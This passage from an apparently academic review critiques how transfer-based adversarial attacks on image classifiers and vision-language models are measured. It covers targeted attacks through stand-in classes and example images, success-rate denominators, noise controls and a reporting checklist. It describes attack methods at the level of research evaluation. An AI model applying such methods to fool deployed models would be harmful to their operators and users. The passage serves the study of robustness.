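| The text differs, according to a string-comparison program | 66.4% |
| The reply differs substantially or completely, according to a judging model | 46.6% |
| The reply contains anything related to the chosen phrase | 0.76% (50 pairs) |
| The reply contains the phrase verbatim or nearly so | 0.03% (2 pairs) |

The first figure is nearly as high as it could have been. BLIP-2 gave unchanged replies in all of its 2,205 pairs, so the program must have counted more than 99% of the other models' replies as changed. A measure that counts nearly every reply as changed can't distinguish a strong attack from a weaker one. The judging model's figures are more informative, although Liu and Lao checked its decisions against those of another model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than people's.

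Self-referenced scores are also affected when a model's replies vary at random. The same clean image may produce two different captions, so the clean score is no longer guaranteed to be 100. *MAA* (2025) notes this variation when it measures the similarity between replies to clean and perturbed images, using the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. To reduce the effect on its comparison of attacks, it compares each attack's replies with the clean replies from all the attacks' tests. It also reports the similarity between randomly shuffled clean replies, which is roughly the score a reply would get if it were unrelated to the image.

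An experimenter could find the upper end of the scale by querying each clean image twice. Suppose two replies to the same clean image have an average similarity of 0.90, and shuffled replies have 0.50. An attack that lowers the similarity to 0.80 has achieved a quarter of the possible drop. Without the second clean query, the drop would appear to be 0.20 from a perfect 1, although half of that is ordinary variation.

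Asking the target a closed question avoids comparing captions. *On Success and Simplicity* asks the target model whether a text matches an image and counts the attack as successful if the reply contains "[mismatch]". But a model that always replied "[mismatch]" would give every attack a 100% success rate, so the rate needs to be compared with the model's replies to clean pairs.

The scorer also needs a rule for replies that fit none of the permitted answers. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) examines this on ordinary benchmarks without attacks. On one two-choice test, Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1% when the grader assigned every unclear reply to one of the options, but 52.2% when it treated those replies as unanswered. If an attack made a model give unclear replies more often without making its clear answers any worse, accuracy could drop sharply under the second rule and much less under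 the first.

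## Targeted success when the source lacks the target class

Because a targeted attack needs one particular label, clean errors and random disturbance barely raise its score. Take a target with 100 classes that mislabels 20% of clean images, and suppose a perturbation has no effect on it. The error rate on the perturbed images is still 20%. But if the experimenter requests each wrong label equally often, the targeted success rate is only about 0.2%. In general, an attack with no control over which wrong label appears scores

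error rate / (K − 1),

where K is the number of classes. Noise that raised the error rate from 20% to 50% would raise the targeted success rate only to about 0.5%.

A targeted attack is still possible when the source model has no output for the desired class. Inkawhich and colleagues target a related source class instead, which they choose from the class correspondence matrix.

### Finding a stand-in

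To build the matrix, the attacker runs clean images from each source class through the target and tabulates the labels it assigns. The target must assign one of its own labels even when none fits, and these labels tend to follow a pattern. For example, a target with a snake class but no lizard class might label 70 of 100 lizard photographs "snake". The attacker can then use the source's lizard class as a stand-in for snake. To make the target label a photograph of a monkey "snake", the attacker perturbs it so that the source model responds as it would to a lizard.

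Inkawhich and colleagues tried two attacks, both with a budget of 16. TMIM raises the source model's output for the stand-in class. The feature distribution attack (FDA) uses small helper models that estimate, from the source model's middle layers, how likely an image is to belong to the stand-in class. It raises those estimates while pushing the image's features away from their original values. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) describes an earlier version of FDA.

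### Three settings and two measures

Two of the three settings split 30 broad classes, each made of five ImageNet classes, evenly between source and target. In Test 1, the source and target have related classes, such as house cats and big cats, or small and large vehicles. In Test 2, the source has all four dog classes, while the target has both cat classes and the small and large vehicles. The third setting uses ImageNet for the source and Places365 for the target.

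The target network labels every starting image correctly, and none of the images belong to the desired class. These conditions left about 3,300 images for each pair of classes and each target network in the first two settings, and 5,000 in the third. Both measures use these images as the denominator, so the error rate is a conditional success rate, and the targeted success rate is the share of the images that receive the desired label.

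The next table averages the published results over all the class pairs tested in each setting.

| Setting | Pairs | Attack | Error rate | Targeted success | Range of targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 11 | TMIM | 27.1% | 7.3% | 1.1% to 13.8% |
| Test 1 | 11 | FDA | 63.5% | 32.5% | 2.1% to 69.2% |
| Test 2 | 10 | TMIM | 27.1% | 5.2% | 1.5% to 8.9% |
| Test 2 | 10 | FDA | 54.5% | 21.1% | 5.6% to 44.8% |
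| ImageNet to Places365 | 20 | TMIM | 57.8% | 2.6% | 0.1% to 10.2% |
| ImageNet to Places365 | 20 | FDA | 85.8% | 33.3% | 6.6% to 80.8% |

On Places365, TMIM caused the target models to misclassify 57.8% of images but produced the desired label on only 2.6%. Its error rate was about twice as high as in Test 1, while its targeted success rate was about a third as high. Judged by error rate alone, TMIM would appear to transfer best to Places365, where its targeted success was lowest. The dataset's many narrow scene classes probably explain much of the extra error.

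Individual pairs differ even more. These are some of the results for FDA:

| Setting | Desired class | Stand-in | Error rate | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | Dog (terrier or retriever) | Spaniel | 75.4% | 69.2% |
| Test 1 | Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 75.8% | 65.3% |
| Test 1 | Large vehicle | Boat | 59.9% | 2.1% |
| Test 1 | Beetle | Insect | 68.0% | 32.0% |
| Test 1 | Beetle | Spider | 45.9% | 5.7% |
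| Test 2 | Large vehicle | Train | 60.8% | 44.8% |
| Test 2 | Fungus | Fruit | 51.7% | 5.6% |
| Places365 | Shoe shop | Shoe shop | 94.8% | 80.8% |
| Places365 | Campsite | Mountain tent | 88.9% | 59.5% |
| Places365 | Church | Altar | 93.4% | 14.1% |
| Places365 | Hot spring | Geyser | 83.7% | 6.6% |

Shoe shop and church have almost the same error rate, but the attack produced "shoe shop" nearly six times as often as "church".

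The highest targeted success rate, 80.8%, is for a class that both models have. Eight of the 20 Places365 pairs involve a shared class, and their average targeted success is 43.7%, compared with 26.4% for the other twelve. The 26.4% average is the relevant one when the source lacks the target class. However, a shared class does not guarantee success. Inkawhich and colleagues count lighthouse among the twelve, although "lighthouse" is another name for ImageNet's "beacon" class, and the attack produced that label only 12.7% of the time.

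The best result in Test 1 also benefits from a looser rule. The source's dog classes corresponded to both of the target's dog classes, so either "terrier" or "retriever" counted as a success. That is reasonable for an attacker who only wants the target to predict a dog class, but no other pair had two acceptable answers.

Inkawhich and colleagues compare their best success rates with the roughly 50% that strong targeted attacks reach between ImageNet models with identical labels. The comparison favors the attacks in Tests 1 and 2, because a target model with 15 broad classes has far fewer possible wrong answers than one with 1,000 narrow classes. Still, it shows that a targeted attack can work even when the source model lacks the target class.

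Targeted success also depends on the class of the starting image. With lizard standing in for snake, FDA succeeded on 84% of monkey photographs and 32% of clothing photographs. With insect standing in for beetle, it succeeded on 51% of terriers and 16% of fungi. These differences are too large to be chance, with up to 250 photographs per class and six target networks. No starting class was best for every pair, so always using the same one wouldn't correct for the effect. Inkawhich and colleagues average over all eligible starting classes, which avoids favouring the easy ones.

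### Chosen pairs or every class

The averages above cover only class pairs that looked promising. For Tests 1 and 2, Inkawhich and colleagues picked the pairs with the strongest relationships in the correspondence matrix of one target, VGG-19. For Places365, they picked 20 promising pairs without giving an exact rule. They chose the pairs using clean images, before any attack, and published the weak results along with the strong ones. This is much better than attacking every pair and reporting only the successes, but it leaves many classes untested.

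The published results give a lower bound on the average targeted success rate over all classes. The next table shows this bound, using the best stand-in for each desired class and counting untested classes as 0% success. It treats the two dog classes in Test 1 as one.

| Setting | Desired classes tried | Average over those tried | Average over all, if the rest failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 8 of 14 | 40.6% | 23.2% |
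| Test 2 | 7 of 15 | 24.5% | 11.4% |
| ImageNet to Places365 | 20 of 365 | 33.3% | 1.8% |

The true averages are probably higher than the last column, since some of the untried classes would surely have worked a little. But Inkawhich and colleagues expect little success where the correspondence is weak, as between birds and big game. Their results support the claim that an attacker can reach some labels reliably, but provide little evidence about whether an attacker could reach one particular scene out of 365.

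The choice of desired class affects ordinary targeted tests as well. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) notes that a cat is easier to turn into a dog than into an aeroplane, and found that results fluctuated a lot when the desired classes were chosen at random. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) deals with this by reporting results for random and most difficult classes separately. Difficulty matters less when the attacker can query the target model during the attack. In a test on 100 images in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), success was 100% for the label the model considered second most likely, with an average of 1.02 queries, and 97% for the least likely label, with an average of 2.20.

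### Labels that images receive anyway

The target model may already assign the desired label to some images before the attack. Inkawhich and colleagues rule this out by starting only from images of other classes that the model labels correctly. The problem is more common under looser definitions of success. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) counts a targeted success whenever the desired class is among the target model's top five predictions. One attack's success rate averaged 20.73% across five target models by this criterion, but 16.71% when images whose clean versions already met it were excluded from the count.

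A targeted success rate that starts at zero doesn't show that the stand-in class caused the later successes, because the target model may tend to assign certain labels to any heavily perturbed image. If it labelled all such images "clothing", an attack aimed at clothing would score 100% whatever stand-in it used. A control with random noise would reveal this, but Inkawhich and colleagues don't report one.

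Some of their weak pairs are better controls than noise would be. In Test 1, FDA produced "large vehicle" on 65.3% of images when small vehicle was the stand-in and on 2.1% when boat was. The budget, source models, targets and eligible images were the same, so the targets weren't giving that label to perturbed images by default. The 2.1% is even below the 4.3% that "large vehicle" would have received if the errors in the boat test had been spread evenly over the 14 wrong labels. The two stand-ins for beetle, with success rates of 32.0% and 5.7%, give similar evidence.

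"Clothing" had only one stand-in, musical instruments, so the same check isn't possible. On that pair, FDA caused many more errors than TMIM (42.5% against 24.8%) but produced the desired label only slightly more often (8.9% against 8.0%). Some of those successes may be images that the target models would have labelled "clothing" after almost any disturbance.

### Queries spent on the matrix

The attack needs queries to build the matrix, but not to perturb an image. Inkawhich and colleagues assume that an attacker can make "a small amount of queries" and see only the predicted labels. For Places365, they ran the entire ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images through a target-side model. An attacker needs to do this only once, and the queries might not look suspicious because the images are clean. However, a query-based attack could use the same number of queries to make 1,000 on each of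 50 images.

Queries alone can produce many targeted successes. Inkawhich and colleagues tested eight pairs from Tests 1 and 2 with a method that uses the target's responses to estimate how to change the image. With 1,000 queries per image, it succeeded on 17% to 43% of images, depending on the pair. FDA alone succeeded on 22% to 65%, and starting with FDA and then using 1,000 queries raised the range to 76% to 89%. A targeted success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of queries made before and during the attack.

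An attacker may not have to query the actual target. The matrices looked much the same for different network designs, and the pairs chosen from VGG-19's matrix also worked on the other five networks in Test 1. FDA's average targeted success was 38% on VGG-19, 39% on DenseNet-169 and between 27% and 32% on the other four, so the choice of pairs doesn't seem to have favoured VGG-19 much. But all six networks were trained on the same images, so the experiment doesn't show whether the matrix would also hold for a target trained on different images of the same classes.

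### An example image instead of a label

*Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi, 2025) introduces CD-MTA, an attack whose generator takes the photograph to perturb and an example image of the desired class. Training makes the source model's middle-layer response to the perturbed photograph resemble its response to the example. The training loss uses no class labels, so the example can show a class the source lacks, and the attack needs neither the stand-in class nor the matrix.

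They trained the generator on 200 ImageNet classes with a budget of 16, then tested it on the seven datasets that Zhang and colleagues had used for untargeted attacks. They requested every class in each target model's list and averaged the results. This removes the advantage of picking promising classes and limits the effect of labels that the target model predicts too often. If a ten-class model labels every perturbed image "frog", the attack scores 100% when tested only on "frog" but 10% when tested on all ten classes.

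The table gives the range of results over three source models and, for birds, cars and aircraft, three target networks. The third column gives the value of the formula from the start of the section at an error rate of 100%. This is roughly the highest score an attack could get without any control over the label, assuming equally common classes. The last column gives results for a rival attack that describes the desired class in words.

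| Target dataset | Classes | Highest score without control | CD-MTA | Rival using words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 0.5% | 5.9% to 12.8% | 0.5% |
| Cars | 196 | 0.5% | 4.8% to 18.7% | 0.6% |
| Aircraft | 100 | 1.0% | 5.3% to 21.1% | 1.7% to 1.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1.0% | 2.9% to 4.3% | 0.9% to 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 11.1% | 9.0% to 13.1% | 8.5% to 9.9% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 11.1% | 5.8% to 6.7% | 9.8% to 10.4% |
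| SVHN | 10 | 11.1% | 15.7% to 19.3% | 9.8% to 9.9% |

CD-MTA's results on birds, cars and aircraft are good evidence of control. Its 12.8% success rate on birds is about 25 times the most an uncontrolled attack could achieve with 200 species. The 13.1% rate on CIFAR-10 is barely above the 10% limit for an uncontrolled attack with ten classes. An earlier attack by Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), which also takes an example image, reached at most 1.6% on the three fine-grained datasets.

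STL-10 is the exception to the claim that CD-MTA beats earlier attacks, because the competing attack scored higher there with all three source models. Its higher scores don't mean that it controlled the label better, since an attack would also score about 10% if the target's predictions were random or the same for every image. CD-MTA's 5.8% to 6.7% is what an attack with no control over the label would score if it made the target misclassify 52% to 60% of images. Gonçalves and colleagues don't report the target's error rate, so readers can't tell whether CD-MTA had any control on STL-10.

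Untargeted attacks have much higher reported rates on the same kinds of target. With one try, the attack in *NAT* had an average error rate of 59% on the bird, car and aircraft classifiers. CD-MTA's average targeted success on them was 14.7% with its best source model, DenseNet-121. The attacks differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder it is to hit a particular label, but it does show that ranking the two rates together would be misleading.

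Gonçalves and colleagues also tested 800 ImageNet classes that the generator had not seen in training. With DenseNet-121 as the source, CD-MTA succeeded 44.1% of the time on an ImageNet ResNet-50, compared with 12.4% to 16.3% on the ResNet-50s trained on birds, cars or aircraft. The source was an ordinary ImageNet classifier that already included those 800 classes, so the 44.1% doesn't measure success when the source lacks the target class.

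They used random noise as a control to check whether attacks aimed at the 800 new classes tended to produce labels from the 200 training classes instead. About 20% of the errors caused by noise fell in the training classes, as expected from their share of the 1,000 classes. The figure was similar for CD-MTA and about 30% for the two rival methods. This suggests that CD-MTA wasn't simply defaulting to the training classes, but the control doesn't measure how often noise produces the requested label.

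### What the attacker already has

Gonçalves and colleagues argue that earlier "cross-domain" targeted attacks used the target's data during training. One paper they criticise, *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), perturbed paintings and tested them on ImageNet classifiers. Its targeted success ranged from 22% to 82%, while CD-MTA's never exceeded 21.1% on foreign datasets. But the 2023 results are averages over only three desired classes (great grey owl, goose and French bulldog), and the attacker had 1,300 ImageNet photographs of each, so the information about those classes came from the target's own domain.

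CD-MTA needs much less, but it still needs an example of the desired class. Gonçalves and colleagues took theirs from the target dataset's evaluation images. They justify this by pointing to face recognition, where an attacker who wants to impersonate someone presumably has a photograph of them. This is a convincing reason to assume the attacker has an example, but the attacker's photograph may look quite unlike the images in the target dataset.

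*Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (2025) tested how such a difference affects two other attacks that rely on example images. For classification, it took the examples from Caltech-256 and targeted 16 classes that Caltech-256 shares with ImageNet. Success was mostly lower than with examples from the same dataset, but it fell less for the attack that averaged over several examples. CD-MTA's published rates may therefore overstate the success of an attacker who has to find an example elsewhere.

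## Putting results on one scale and reporting them

Papers often rescale a transfer result so that readers can compare it with others. One common method divides the number of images that fool the target by the number that fool the source. This ratio depends on how a paper treats images that did not fool the source.

Suppose the source and target both label 1,000 clean images correctly, and the attack then has these effects:

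| | Target fooled | Target not fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Source fooled | 240 | 360 |
| Source not fooled | 60 | 340 |

The joint rate is the share of all images that fool both models (24%). The conditional transfer rate is the share of images fooling the source that also fool the target (240 out of 600, or 40%). The target's conditional success rate is the share of all images that fool the target, whether or not they fool the source (300 images, or 30%).

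Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, prefers the conditional transfer rate because the joint rate also depends on how accurate the two models are and how well the attack works on the source. If a longer attack fooled the source on 900 images and 40% of those still fooled the target, the joint rate would rise to 36% while the conditional rate stayed at 40%. The conditional rate is therefore a good choice for studying how alike two models are. It also measures the success of an attacker who tests every image on the source and sends the target only the ones that worked. An attacker who sends every image would succeed 30% of the time, and the conditional rate leaves out 60 of those 300 successes.

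It can leave out most of the successes. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested OPS, an attack designed for transfer, with 500 images on classifiers trained to resist attacks. Images made on ConvNeXt-B fooled that model 4.4% of the time and ViT-B 9.6% of the time, so at least 26 of the 48 images that fooled ViT-B had failed on the source. Zhao and Stamm's transfer score, which divides success on the target by success on the source, would be 218%.

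Published rates don't always follow the paper's own definition. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) defines "fooling rate" as the share of source-fooling images that also fool the target. But with ResNet-50 as the source, its published rates for all but one type of network are exact multiples of 0.02 percentage points, which is one image out of the 5,000 in the test set. One attack, IR, fooled ResNet-50 on only 4,642 images, and shares of 4,642 would not be multiples of 0.02 points so consistently, so the denominator was probably all 5,000 images.

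The choice of denominator can change which attack ranks higher. On a spiking network converted from VGG-16, the published success rates are 60.28% for the IR attack and 63.22% for the VMI attack. If those figures count only images that also fooled the source, dividing them by the attacks' success rates on the source (92.84% and 99.06%) gives 64.9% for IR and 63.8% for VMI.

The two denominators are the same when every image fools the source, which is common. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), ran attacks for much longer than usual and found that success on the source models reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the target continued to rise. Fooling the source is therefore a poor sign that an image will transfer to the target.

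When the label spaces differ, it may be meaningless to say that an attack fooled the source. An ImageNet classifier has no correct answer for a lazuli bunting, so an attack can't make its answer wrong. Counting any change in the source's prediction as a success would include a change from one wrong bird to another. Similarly, a photograph of a dog has no correct diagnosis for the pneumonia network ChexNet, and any threshold for a "changed" diagnosis would be arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues' generator is designed to disrupt a middle layer, not to change the source's label. In all these cases, it is safer to divide the number of successes by the number of images the target labelled correctly before the attack, and to report any change in the source's output separately.

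### Dividing by a direct attack on the target

To allow for targets that are hard to fool, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also reports the normalised rate mentioned earlier, which it calls nTASR:

nTASR = success rate of transferred images / success rate of the same attack made directly on the target.

The direct attack requires access to the target, which a researcher has even though the simulated attacker doesn't. The ratio also doesn't need a label from the source, so it works when label spaces differ.

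In one test, PGD images made with a budget of 4 on a ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks fooled a similarly trained ViT-B 8.4% of the time and ConvNeXt-B 1.4%. Run directly on each target, PGD succeeded on 42.0% and 14.2% of images. Dividing the first pair of rates by the second gives normalised rates of 20% and 9.9%. ViT-B looks six times as vulnerable as ConvNeXt-B by the raw rates but only twice as vulnerable after normalisation. All the classifiers labelled the 500 test images correctly before the attack, so clean errors don't affect these figures.

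The ratio becomes unreliable when the direct attack rarely works. In another test, the source was an ordinary ResNet-50 and the target was the version trained to resist attacks:

| Attack | Transferred | Direct | nTASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.4% (2 images) | 32.2% (161 images) | 1.2% |
| P2FA | 0.6% (3 images) | 2.0% (10 images) | 30% |

P2FA's normalised rate is 24 times as high, although it fooled the target on only one more image. The study reports nTASR only when the direct success rate is above zero, a rule too weak to exclude this case.

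Even with larger counts, the ratio favours attacks that are weak when made directly on the target. Across the 12 pairs of resistant classifiers, PGD and OPS have almost the same average transfer rate, 5.8% and 5.9%, but their average normalised rates, calculated from the published figures, are 18% and 48%. OPS scores higher only because it is worse at attacking these classifiers directly. A fair comparison of attacks divides every transfer rate by the success rate of the same strong direct attack.

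For transfer between domains, the same attack made on a source from the target's own domain is a more useful reference. With the noise rate subtracted from both, the ratio is

(other-domain source − noise) / (same-domain source − noise).

Naseer and colleagues report the numbers needed for this calculation for generators trained on comics, with VGG-19 as the target and a budget of 10. Noise changed 23.59% of labels, the ChexNet generator 48.47% and the ResNet-152 generator 88.84%. The gain over noise from ChexNet was therefore about 38% of the gain from ResNet-152, the ImageNet source. This ratio also becomes unstable if the same-domain attack barely beats noise.

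### Scores in different units

It is even harder to combine results across tasks. Qu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples*, tried to make photographs useless for training models. They altered training images within a budget of 8, trained new models on them and tested those models. This is not an attack on a finished model, but it raises the same problem of comparing damage across tasks. Here are some of their results:

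| Task and score | Unaltered images | Random noise | CUDA (earlier method) | MCT-UEG (their method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (mIoU) | 41.1 | 39.0 | 41.0 | 21.5 |
| Scene recognition (accuracy) | 71.0 | 69.4 | 68.1 | 45.2 |
| Keypoints (mean absolute error) | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Filling in missing areas (FID) | 59.3 | 60.1 | 63.9 | 80.4 |

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones. Damage lowers the first two scores and raises the last two, so averaging the raw numbers would make no sense.

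Percentage changes don't solve the problem. With MCT-UEG, mIoU falls by 48% and accuracy by 36%, while the keypoint error rises by 432% and FID by 36%. The average change is 138%, and more than three quarters of it comes from keypoints. If we divide the clean error by the damaged error instead, the 432% rise becomes an 81% fall, and doing the same for FID brings the average down to 48%. Both calculations are correct, but neither average has a clear meaning.

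Qu and colleagues report each task separately, which also shows where a method does no better than noise. For example, CUDA hurt performance at segmentation less than random noise did, but hurt performance at filling in missing areas more.

Averaging results across tasks can be misleading even when the units match. In a second experiment, CUDA lowered average precision from 43.7 to 9.7 for outlining objects, but only from 48.7 to 46.8 for drawing boxes around them. The drops were 34 and 1.9 points, so their average, about 18 points, is far from both.

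A paper can still give a short summary by counting the tasks on which an attack beats noise. It could also put each score on a scale from its clean value to the score of a model that ignores the image. This scale works for accuracy, mIoU and keypoint error, but not as well for FID, which has no natural worst value.

### Rules from existing benchmarks

Existing guidelines mostly assume that source and target share the same labels. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced TA-Bench, which compares more than 30 attacks on ImageNet. It uses 5,000 images that all the targets label correctly and a perturbation budget of 8. For most attacks, each of ten models serves as the source in turn. The benchmark tunes each attack on 500 other images and gives competing attacks equal computation.

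Applying the last two rules overturned several published claims. Three attacks average their calculations over many altered copies of each image, but simple baselines that did the same amount of averaging lowered the targets' accuracy further. Adding another attack, NAA, to a basic method reduced average accuracy from 91.58% to 72.65%. Adding it to a stronger combination of standard techniques made almost no difference, with accuracy at 42.60% compared with 42.42% without it.

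The same combination also beat the generators used in earlier cross-domain comparisons. With ResNet-152 as the source, ImageNet targets averaged 68.24% accuracy against Zhang and colleagues' generator, 69.96% against CDA and 31.14% against the combination. The generators might still be better on birds or house numbers, which TA-Bench doesn't test. A fair cross-domain comparison should include the combination, which could use the source's prediction for each clean image as the label to attack.

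Li and colleagues also let each target resize and crop images in its usual way. Skipping this step lowered average accuracy under a basic attack from 87.79% to 86.16%, which made the attack look slightly stronger. The effect could be larger when the targets' image sizes range from 32 to 448 pixels.

Two of TA-Bench's rules need changing for mismatched labels. A bird classifier and a car classifier have no common set of correctly labelled images, so each needs its own set. The experimenter should also tune on some domains and test on others, because the attacker is supposed to know nothing about the target's domain, and tuning on separate images from that domain would still reveal something about it.

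Suya and colleagues reviewed 164 attacks and classified them by what the attacker knows. Their criteria include whether the attacker can query the target, what the target returns, and whether the attacker's data overlaps completely, partially or not at all with the target's images and labels. They recommend comparing attacks only when the attackers have the same knowledge.

Attacks should be compared with the same knowledge, as an experiment with queries shows. An attack that used four local models needed an average of 1,242 queries, against 2,317 for a rival that used none. When Suya and colleagues let the rival use the same local models, it needed only 117. The rule applies fully when label spaces differ, so a rival to CD-MTA should also have its example image, and a rival to Inkawhich and colleagues' attack should also have their correspondence matrix.

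They also recommend giving attacks equal running time instead of equal numbers of steps. One targeted attack, MIDI-FGSM, rose from under 20% success to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough. It also overtook another attack that had been slightly ahead after 100 steps, because each MIDI-FGSM step took about half as long.

For generators, the comparison depends on the number of images. Suppose a generator takes ten hours to train and then perturbs images almost instantly, while another attack needs five seconds per image. The generator saves time only after 7,200 images.

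Suya and colleagues advise running attacks until success on the target stops rising, but a real attacker can't see when that happens. On one target trained to resist attacks, success peaked after about ten steps, although the attack's objective on the source kept improving. For cross-domain tests, the experimenter should use other targets to choose the number of steps, then keep that number fixed.

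The 2026 benchmark of Wang and colleagues has different defaults: a budget of 16, ten steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones, and ResNet-50 as the usual source. It compares attacks only within categories, such as those that transform the image or those that train a generator. Petrov and Hospedales similarly suggested comparing only related attacks that change images by similar amounts. Such comparisons make it easier to see what a new technique adds, but they don't show whether a cross-domain attacker should use a generator at all.

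The benchmark's averages also include success on the source model itself. Excluding the source lowers the average for the basic iterative attack, I-FGSM, from 27.7% to 21.7%, and for the older one-step attack, FGSM, from 30.3% to 28.7%. FGSM therefore leads by 7.0 points in transfer, compared with 2.6 in the published averages.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* argues that a budget of 16 is too large for untargeted tests, because a strong enough disturbance can lower accuracy on many models without exploiting any weakness they share. OPS images made on ResNet-50 fooled three other networks 71.9% of the time at that budget and 14.3% at a budget of 4. Adding a smaller budget to cross-domain tests is sensible, but it doesn't replace a noise control.

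Yu and colleagues propose counting how many targets each perturbed image fools, or requiring it to fool all of them. Either rule could work with mismatched labels if every target has a correct label for the photograph. They also propose averaging all the targets' outputs into a single prediction, which requires the targets to share a label list.

### Changing the images and the model separately

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* separates two kinds of mismatch by testing four cases. The source and target have either the same architecture or different ones, and the test faces come from either the detectors' training dataset (FaceForensics++) or another dataset (Celeb-DF-v2). The table gives average success rates for three attacks with a budget of 9.

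| Test faces | Architecture | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training dataset | Same | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| Training dataset | Different | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| Other dataset | Same | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| Other dataset | Different | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

Changing the architecture lowered success by 10 to 26 points on familiar faces but raised it by 1 to 6 points on unfamiliar ones. A study that changed the architecture and the familiarity of the faces at the same time would have missed this difference.

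All five detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, so "cross-dataset" here means that the test images come from a different dataset, not that the source and target models were trained on different data. The detectors also share the same two labels, so the design doesn't test label mismatch.

The study describes success rates of around 50% on the other dataset as a credible threat, but with two labels, a detector that guessed at random would be wrong half the time. Before the attack, the detectors' AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real face, was 95.4% on the familiar dataset and 79.8% on the other. If the scores for real and fake faces followed bell curves of equal width, and the classes were balanced, a detector with an AUC of 79.8% would misclassify at least 28% of faces without any attack. The study defines success as misclassification after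 the attack and doesn't mention excluding faces that were already misclassified.

PGD's 65.1% is also surprisingly low, because in that case the source and target are the same trained detector. Perhaps the attack pushed images away from the detector's prediction instead of the true label. With two labels, reversing a wrong prediction corrects it, so an attack that reversed every prediction would have a "success rate" equal to the clean accuracy, perhaps around 70%. Image-by-image results would show whether this happened.

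The same study shows how averaging ratios can mislead. Training the detectors on PGD images raised the average attack success rate on the other dataset from 53.0% to 58.4% with the same architecture. Yet the study reports a 10.3% reduction, presumably because it averaged separate percentage changes. Suppose training lowers one success rate from 10% to 2% and raises another from 60% to 80%. The average success rate rises from 35% to 41%, but the two percentage changes (−80% and +33%) average to a 23% reduction.

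*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* separates more factors. Its 60 detectors combine six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of training images. To measure the effect of a shared architecture, for example, it compares source-target pairs that share an architecture with pairs that don't, keeping pretraining and training images the same. The table shows how many percentage points conditional success rises when source and target share each feature.

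| Shared feature | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type of architecture | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Sharing training images added 3 points with one attack and 19 with the other, so a single attack can't show how much a data mismatch matters in general. Shared pretraining also had an effect, which makes it more important to know whether ChexNet started from ImageNet weights.

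Results that involve the same detector aren't independent, so the study recalculated each effect with one detector left out at a time. The 95% interval for the effect of sharing an architecture under AutoAttack is 18.9 to 25.8 points. The study trained each combination only once, so this interval doesn't fully cover variation between training runs.

The same method could measure the effect of label mismatch. An experimenter could train several source models on the same images, some with the target's classes and some with other classes. Retraining each version several times would provide the control that Zhao and Stamm's experiment lacked.

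### A minimum report

The next table lists what a paper needs to report for readers to compare its transfer results with others. The last column applies the list to the X-ray generator's results in Naseer and colleagues' ChexNet table.

| What to report | Error it prevents | Can readers recover it for ChexNet? |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in images, classes, architecture and pretraining | Taking a 99% rate between two ImageNet models for transfer from medicine | Mostly, but ChexNet's starting weights are uncertain |
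| Clean score | Thinking STL-10 suffered more than CIFAR-10 because its accuracy ended lower | Approximately, from PyTorch's figures |
| Paired outcomes: each image's result before and after the attack | Counting corrected mistakes as damage | No |
| Conditional success rate | Crediting the attack with the target's own errors | Only as a range |
| Matched noise | Crediting the source with what any disturbance would do | Partly, because the noise may have been weaker |
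| The same attack from a same-domain source | Blaming the domain gap when the attack is weak everywhere | Only for other generators, such as the one trained on comics |
| Budget and image size | Comparing 88% at a budget of 32 with results at 10 | The budget, but not the exact resizing |
| Number of tries per image | Ranking the best of forty tries above a stronger single try | Yes, one |
| Equal tuning and computing time for rival attacks | Mistaking better settings for a better method, as with PGD on YOLOv3 | Not needed, since noise is the only rival |
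| Label-matching rule | Getting 15% or 50% from the same replies about baseballs | Not needed, since the target's own labels are compared |
| Results for each target | Assuming that an average over CIFAR and SVHN describes both | Yes, for three targets |
| Sampling error and variation between training runs | Treating chance differences as improvements | Sampling error only |

The range for the conditional success rate comes from combining the fooling rate with the two accuracies. Let A be the clean accuracy, D the accuracy drop and F the fooling rate. By the earlier identity linking F and D, the attack can have corrected at most (F − D) / 2 of all images. The conditional success rate must therefore lie between

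D / A and (F + D) / (2A).

For the X-ray generator on VGG-19 at a budget of 10, this gives a range of 30.8% to 43.6%. Without the fooling rate, the upper limit would be 68.9%. Reporting both measures therefore narrows the range considerably, even when the paper doesn't report paired outcomes.

It helps less when the effect is small. On ResNet-50, the range is 11.0% to 20.0% for the X-ray generator and 7.1% to 15.4% for noise. The ranges overlap, so the published totals don't prove that the generator turned more correct answers into wrong ones than noise did. The generator probably did, because accuracy was 3 points lower under the attack, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

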